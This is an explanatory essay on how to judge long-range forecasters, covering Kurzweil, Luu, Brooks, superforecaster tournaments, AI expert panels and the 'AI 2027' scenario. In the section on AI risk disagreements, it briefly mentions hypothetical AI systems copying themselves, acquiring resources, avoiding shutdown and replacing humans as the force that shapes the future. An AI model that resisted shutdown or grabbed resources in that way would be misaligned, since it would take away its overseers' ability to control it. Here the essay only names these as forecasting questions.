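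Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* They all agreed on only five statements, which they rated false. All five were about lifelike images and touch in virtual reality, so they are closer to one large error than to five independent ones.

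*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. They gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends this prediction because some people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but few people would find it informative.

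The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score. An admirer had cited a Wikipedia list of predictions to support the 86% figure. Luu went through the same list and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

| Who judged | What they judged | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% |
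| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the lists differ and the volunteers' figures include "weakly true". But the 86% is hard to believe, because no outside judge gave a figure close to it.

Kurzweil's defenders often say he gets the technology right but is about ten years early. Several of his predictions about speech recognition and translation did come true late. Whether lateness matters depends on how you want to use the forecast, but Kurzweil thinks it matters a lot. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying the pace of technology because he saw that businesses often fail by getting the timing wrong, even when they can build what they planned.

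None of these scores has a baseline. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, he conceded that there was no decent way to establish one. Another reader had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, and remembered noting in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. If he found his copy, he could compare Kurzweil's accuracy with that of an interested teenager in 1999, which might serve as a partial baseline. The comparison would somewhat favor the teenager, because judging a prediction is easier than thinking of it.

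### Why Luu looks at methods

Luu scored other futurists as well as Kurzweil. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and dropped those with too few predictions that he could find and judge. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, did best with 10%. Most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to score.

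For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, made nine scorable predictions about software and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved public bets. Luu also praised memos from the 1990s by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives, who foresaw that the web browser could matter more than any operating system. However, the memos give too few dates for their predictions to be scored.

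Luu admits that choosing these forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. Their tasks were also easier in some respects. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, in his own industry. Caplan waits for someone to say something rash and then bets against it, which is sensible, but his 100% hit rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because the United Kingdom left a month after the deadline.

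Luu mainly wanted to learn which ways of reasoning had failed in the past and then look for them in new forecasts, because most people forecasting for 2050 have no long-range record yet to rank them by. The futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. They seldom examined their mistakes, whereas Yegge graded himself more harshly than Luu had.

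A reader in 2001 could have checked the basis for Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy without waiting to see how it turned out. He wrote that year that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year every year, so anyone still alive then could expect to live indefinitely. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Growth in life expectancy had also been steady or slowing since 1950.

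Checking a forecaster's reasons also reveals lucky hits. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that people would back up important data online, but his reason was that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks, even though people could already buy much larger portable disks and tapes. Luu gave him credit for the prediction. Dixon's 10% score would have been even lower if Luu had also required the reason to be right.

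### Can both of them be right?

Karnofsky and Luu reach such different verdicts partly because they studied different people. Luu's list did not include Asimov, and Arb's did not include Kaku. They also asked different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range forecasters are hopeless, and getting half their predictions right over 30 years is reasonable evidence that they aren't. Luu asks whether a particular futurist is reliable enough to depend on, and an accuracy of 3 or 10% is too low for that.

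Karnofsky and Luu both assess Kurzweil. Karnofsky relies on Armstrong's volunteers and rates him between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with notable hits. Luu thinks Kurzweil's method is broken. The low scores support Luu's view on whether to believe Kurzweil's next date, since Kurzweil has kept using the same method and pushing dates back. But a reader in 1999 who wanted a list of technologies to watch could have got some use out of his forecasts, even though they scored 24%.

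Neither verdict is enough to assign a probability to a new forecast. For that, you would need to know how often equally surprising forecasts came true, and how much better the forecaster did than a simple rule. Arb's difficulty ratings are a start on the first. People can use Luu's approach on a forecast before its date arrives, but Luu had seen the outcomes before he decided which reasoning was superficial, and it is easy to find faults in an argument once you know its conclusion was false. In a better test, judges would rate the reasoning in old arguments with the names and outcomes removed, then compare their ratings with what happened. Whether someone's past accuracy predicts their later accuracy is a separate question.

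### A record made in advance

Scorers could avoid many of these disputes if forecasters wrote down dates and tests when they made their predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did much of this on 1 January 2018, when he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050.

Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "NET 2028" means that an event will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means that it will happen by that year, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means that it won't happen before 2050. Brooks explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he has never changed the wording of the original predictions. He only adds comments and colours each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic once it has passed. After eight years, he judged that the predictions had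 held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had probably thought him very pessimistic.

He also says that at the end of 2017 he thought Bitcoin's price was absurd and considered predicting when it would fall to $200. He left that prediction out because he had no experience with such prices. His record is therefore evidence about how well he forecasts in fields he knows, which is how he would want people to use it.

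In the summer of 2026, Brooks stopped using the long tables. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settles seven more predictions before their dates and counts 19 still open. One of the seven was that companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week, no earlier than 2022 but by 2026. The only two companies in the business have paused their flights, so he was right that this wouldn't happen before 2022 but wrong that it would happen by 2026.

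That prediction could fail in either direction, but most of Brooks's predictions have only a "no earlier than" date. For example, he said electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he was right, but he would be equally right if they took until 2060. A baseline forecaster who always says "it won't have happened yet" would get every such prediction right too. Brooks looks much better against a baseline of believing what companies promise. Many of his predictions answered confident announcements by executives, and readers who followed him instead would have been less disappointed. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out his calibration or a Brier score.

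Brooks is also his own judge, and has had to interpret his own words much as Arb interpreted Heinlein's. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major US city would arrive no earlier than 2032. To a passenger, Waymo already seems to offer this, which would make his forecast too pessimistic. Brooks objects that Waymo's staff can still give the cars instructions remotely, so the company hasn't delivered what people were promising in 2018. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing" and says he wants to claim accuracy for them. He may be right about what everyone meant by "driverless", but the table didn't define it, and a stricter scorer could reasonably count the forecast as wrong.

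In a related prediction, he said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services like Waymo's as driverless for this purpose. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he thinks the prediction will hold even under the looser definition. Changing a criterion after eight years is normally a bad sign, but he announced the change, gave his reason and made the prediction easier to prove wrong.

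Brooks will also track five predictions he made in 2025, which run to the start of 2036. They are less precise than his earlier ones. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. A scorer in 2036 will have to decide what counts as pathetic, unless Brooks names a task that the robots must fail for the prediction to be correct, such as buttoning a shirt within a minute.

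## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the long range

Rodney Brooks thinks his 2018 predictions have held up pretty well so far, and some of them run to 2050. It is tempting to believe the remaining ones for that reason. People argue the same way for superforecasters, and for anyone who saw the recent progress in AI coming. The argument has three premises:

1. This person was right about the last few years.
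2. Accuracy is a lasting trait.
3. The long-range question draws on the same skill.

We should trust a person's long-range forecast more than other people's if the person has been accurate so far, that accuracy lasts, and the same skill works decades ahead. The evidence that accuracy lasts is decent, but the evidence that the same skill works decades ahead is much thinner. Many people who seem to have been right haven't answered enough questions for anyone to tell.

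### How many right answers it takes

Suppose one forecaster is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and another on 50%, no better than a coin flip. That is a big difference in skill, but it is hard to detect from a few questions. If each answers ten, the worse forecaster will do at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time.

To find out how many questions you need, compare the expected gap between their hit rates, 10 percentage points, with its standard error, which is roughly how far luck typically moves the gap. If each forecaster answers n independent questions, the standard error is

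√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n) = 0.7/√n

With ten questions each, the standard error is 22 points, more than twice the expected gap. Researchers commonly want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they attribute it to more than luck. The expected gap reaches that size at about 190 questions each, but the observed gap will still fall short about half the time. They would need about 380 questions each for the observed gap to reach the threshold four times out of five.

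Tournament organisers can assess accuracy with fewer questions because their forecasters all answer the same ones and give probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or a no. But if a commentator has correctly called two elections and a stock-market crash, those three predictions are too few to judge the commentator's accuracy.

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to get a single question right as one who is right 50% of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of skill. A correct bold forecast can be stronger evidence. Suppose skilled forecasters get a certain kind of bold forecast right 30% of the time and everyone else gets it right 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 10. If 10 of 1,000 commentators are skilled and each commentator makes one such forecast, about 3 of the skilled commentators and 30 of the others will be right. If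 a television programme then interviews one of these 33 about her success, there is only about a 9% chance that she is skilled.

The evidence is weaker still if each commentator makes 50 such calls over a career and mentions only the hits. About 78% of unskilled commentators will then have at least one hit to mention, and the ratio drops from 10 to about 1.3.

### Whether accuracy lasts

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that followed experts' forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

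The experts in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they barely did better than someone who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor, and Collins complains that people who cite Tetlock's book to mock experts rarely mention this.

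A group can be mediocre on average and still contain a few people who are consistently good. In 2011 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they recruited volunteers online, picked out the most accurate 2%, who became the original superforecasters, and put them into teams. Their entry won the tournament and also beat the intelligence services' own analysts.

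The top 2% of any large group will include some lucky people, so the fair test is how they do on later questions that played no part in choosing them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Mellers and others that found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. This is good evidence that accuracy lasts, but there is no comparable evidence for the futurists whose old books people score.

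Some of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from their teams, since the organisers grouped them with other strong forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, but those scores are for forecasts combined across many people. A single superforecaster giving her own opinion in an interview may be less accurate.

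### What changes as the horizon gets longer

Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years. Following the news closely and adjusting forecasts quickly helps over such periods, for example when a parliament postpones a vote. These habits would help with a forecast for 2100 only if it were made shortly before then.

Short-range and long-range questions also differ in their probabilities. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Long-range questions about disasters often have probabilities near 1% or lower. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, another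 gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecast implied a 37% chance of no disasters and the second a 90% chance, so the result favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1, and we would still have little idea who was right even though they differed tenfold on every question.

People are also less sure what they mean by such small numbers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in the accompanying report. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and that superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, would probably be less affected.

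Few studies have scored probability forecasts that reached decades ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It compared forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with what happened over 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters "a sporting chance", the researchers chose things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders.

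So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and knowledge of a subject can still help. But the advantage depended on the subject, even though nuclear weapons and borders are both slow-changing parts of world politics. A forecaster's success on nuclear weapons is no good reason to prefer her on borders, let alone on artificial intelligence, which has been changing faster.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

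The best attempt to connect short-range accuracy with long-range views began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They spent months forecasting, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. Some questions covered the period to 2100, and others only the next few years.

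By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

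This is a mild test of whether accuracy carries over. The organisers had invited the superforecasters because of their records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. On questions about technology and weapons up to three years ahead, the superforecasters were no more accurate than people who knew the subject.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

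| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each line, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results all improved because language models got better faster than people expected, so they are not independent. They are closer to one surprise than to four, and a ratio of perhaps 4 to 1 in the experts' favour is more sensible than the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four together.

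Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to be capturing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

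In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, so their forecasts were further off on AI and closer on hydrogen. A habit of expecting slow change can therefore look like skill or bias, depending on which questions resolve first. Their short-range record doesn't settle whom to believe about 2100 unless you already know whether change over the rest of the century will more closely resemble that in AI or hydrogen.

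Individual participants also failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat "no change", but they did not beat "the trend continues".

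### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then checked whether participants with better short-range scores had different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This finding is limited because nobody knows what will happen by 2100, so the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with long-range opinions. The participants who were more accurate in the short range may still turn out to be better at the long range. But assuming that they will makes little difference for now, because giving their forecasts more weight hardly changes the estimates.

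The test could also have missed a weak correlation. With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Also, 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

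Long-range forecasts differ much more between experts and superforecasters than between people with different measured accuracy on short-range questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy sided with the superforecasters for three reasons. Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk, people who gave high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and "scant" evidence on track records favoured superforecasters. He cited one study in which superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the range of effects that development programmes would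 have several years later, but he called that task "a far cry" from forecasting biological catastrophes over a century.

The accuracy results, which came out two years after Clancy wrote, remove much of the support for his argument from track records, because superforecasters were not more accurate on the questions that have resolved so far. His choice might still be right, but participants' skill at predicting one another's forecasts doesn't rule out that they are all wrong.

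The experts' figures are also open to doubt, because people willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers may not be typical of their fields. According to readers who went through the tournament report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes risks from AI unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the same readers.

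The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. A Big Think article about the tournament includes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin to learn whether short-range and long-range accuracy are correlated.

### Opponents who agree about the next few years

Short-range results can't settle a long-range dispute if both sides made the same short-range forecasts. This was largely the case for AI in the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. If a worried forecaster and a relaxed one both give a 70% chance to an event that then happens, their records improve by the same amount. The likelihood ratio between their views of 2100 is 1, so the event favors neither view.

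In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed this up by bringing together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that they spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

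The best short-range question found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between two typical opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. In the interview, Karger says this result saddened him most because he had hoped short-range questions would explain the dispute.

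The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mostly about later events. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would think better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force that determines the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The world in 2030 would probably look much the same whichever of them is right.

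### A record in the same field

Someone could object that most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of track record. Superforecasters became famous for forecasting geopolitics, so it isn't very surprising that they misjudged AI. On this view, someone who has forecast AI well for five years, using an explicit model of how it improves, deserves more trust about AI in 2045 than someone who is good at forecasting elections.

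A record of accurate short-range forecasts is some reason to trust a forecaster's long-range ones, because it shows that she understands at least some of what drives the field. A model that has made correct forecasts is also better than one that hasn't. But several models can make the same correct short-range forecasts and still give different long-range ones.

Suppose a country has 1,000 driverless taxis, and the number is doubling every year. One forecaster expects this to continue. Another expects nearly the same growth at first, but thinks the market will be full at a million taxis, so that growth slows as the number gets closer to that limit. Here is what a standard growth curve with that limit gives:

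| Years from now | Growth continues | Growth slows near a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 7,900 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 204,000 |
| 15 | 33 million | 970,000 |

After three years, both forecasters have an explicit model and an excellent record in the same field, and nobody can tell them apart. By year 15, one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 30.

A record of accurate forecasts about AI also covers only part of most long-range questions about it. The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Predicting test scores accurately shows skill on only the first of these. Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists went wrong at a similar step, in going from what a program could do to what hospitals would do with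 it.

Forecasters who concentrate on AI can do quite well a year ahead. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted the best scores on five tests of AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
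| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, even though one score roughly doubled and the other rose twentyfold. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because a new model, o3, had already raised that score to 24% around the time of the survey. Two other forecasts were too low and one was too high. These forecasts were much more accurate than the 2022 tournament's forecasts about AI, but they were made by different people, one year ahead, after AI's progress had become obvious. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing the field and how much from the shorter time span.

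The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should help to separate these explanations, because it regularly surveys the same people about the same field. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel includes 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts and superforecasters mostly agree, though the superforecasters expect slightly less progress, as they did in 2022. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

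At least one of their forecasts already looks far too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, which the forecast didn't cover. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

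The panel's underestimates of AI's test scores are a reason to move its median date of 2050 for general AI earlier, since faster progress on tests should bring the date closer. But the panel's definition of general AI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and much of that work has little to do with mathematics tests. The panel has also forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If that forecast also proves too low, the case for an earlier date will be considerably stronger, because the panel will have underestimated AI's use at work as well as its test scores.

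### "AI 2027" after its first year

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research in 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. It included many specific predictions for 2025. When the authors graded these, they found that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later put the figure nearer 75%.

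These forecasters graded their own predictions, as Ray Kurzweil did when he rated 86% of his correct. But they reported that they had been too aggressive, and forecasters have little reason to invent a result like that.

The simplest way to use the grade is to assume that the scenario is basically right but somewhat early, and to lengthen its timeline in proportion. If everything continues at 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen after about 37 months, in May 2028. At 75%, it would happen after 32 months, in December 2027.

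That calculation assumes that the later steps work like the early ones. In 2025, people improved AI systems mainly by spending more on computing and finding better training methods. The later part of the scenario depends on AI systems speeding up AI research enough to make progress self-reinforcing. The grades for 2025 barely test whether that will happen, and somebody could be right about the early steps but wrong about this one if, for example, a shortage of computers for experiments limits progress.

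A reader might reasonably become more confident in a scenario as its early steps happen, because fewer steps remain that could fail. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance if the ones before it have happened. The whole scenario starts with a 17% chance, which rises to 24% after the first step happens and 34% after the second, even though each remaining step still has the same 70% chance.

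How much a scenario's accurate early steps support its later ones depends on how likely other views made those early steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who expect a feedback loop in AI research would have given an 80% chance to progress as fast as 2025's, and people who expect steady progress without the loop would have given 60%. The ratio is 1.33, which raises a 20% belief in the loop to only 25%. The same progress would be much stronger evidence for the loop if the alternative were that AI was about to stall. People who mention only the comparison with a stall can make the scenario's ending look much better supported than it is.

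### Forecasts that would test a long-range view

A long-range forecast becomes testable when the forecaster names a nearer-term event that her opponents think more or less likely than she does. She should also state in advance how each result would change her forecast. Otherwise, she can explain any result afterwards as consistent with it.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a useful question. A forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. She gives some event before 2030 a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, has to equal her current estimate, and it does (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). If the average were higher or lower, she would already expect to move her estimate in that direction,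 and should do so now.

Some forecasting questions are informative only if they resolve one way. One of the tournament questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts' view by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters' view by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is very little evidence after eight years of waiting. A question to which one group gave 30% and the other 70% would provide useful evidence either way.

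The date should also be late enough for the forecasts to differ clearly. In the taxi example, the two forecasts are too close to test after three years, but they differ by a quarter by the eighth year, so nobody has to wait until the fifteenth. For the loop in "AI 2027", a forecaster could predict how much AI systems will speed up a laboratory's research by the end of 2028, measured by a trial that randomly assigns research tasks to be done with or without them. Someone who expects an explosion should predict a much larger speedup than someone who expects steady progress. Test scores are a poor substitute because both forecasters expect them to rise.

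The institute says it is still an open question how much good forecasts for 2030 should make us trust the same people's forecasts for 2100. Forecasters can help answer it by writing down how much each 2030 result would change their own figure for 2100. If a forecaster says no result would change her figure, by her own account those results can't support it either.
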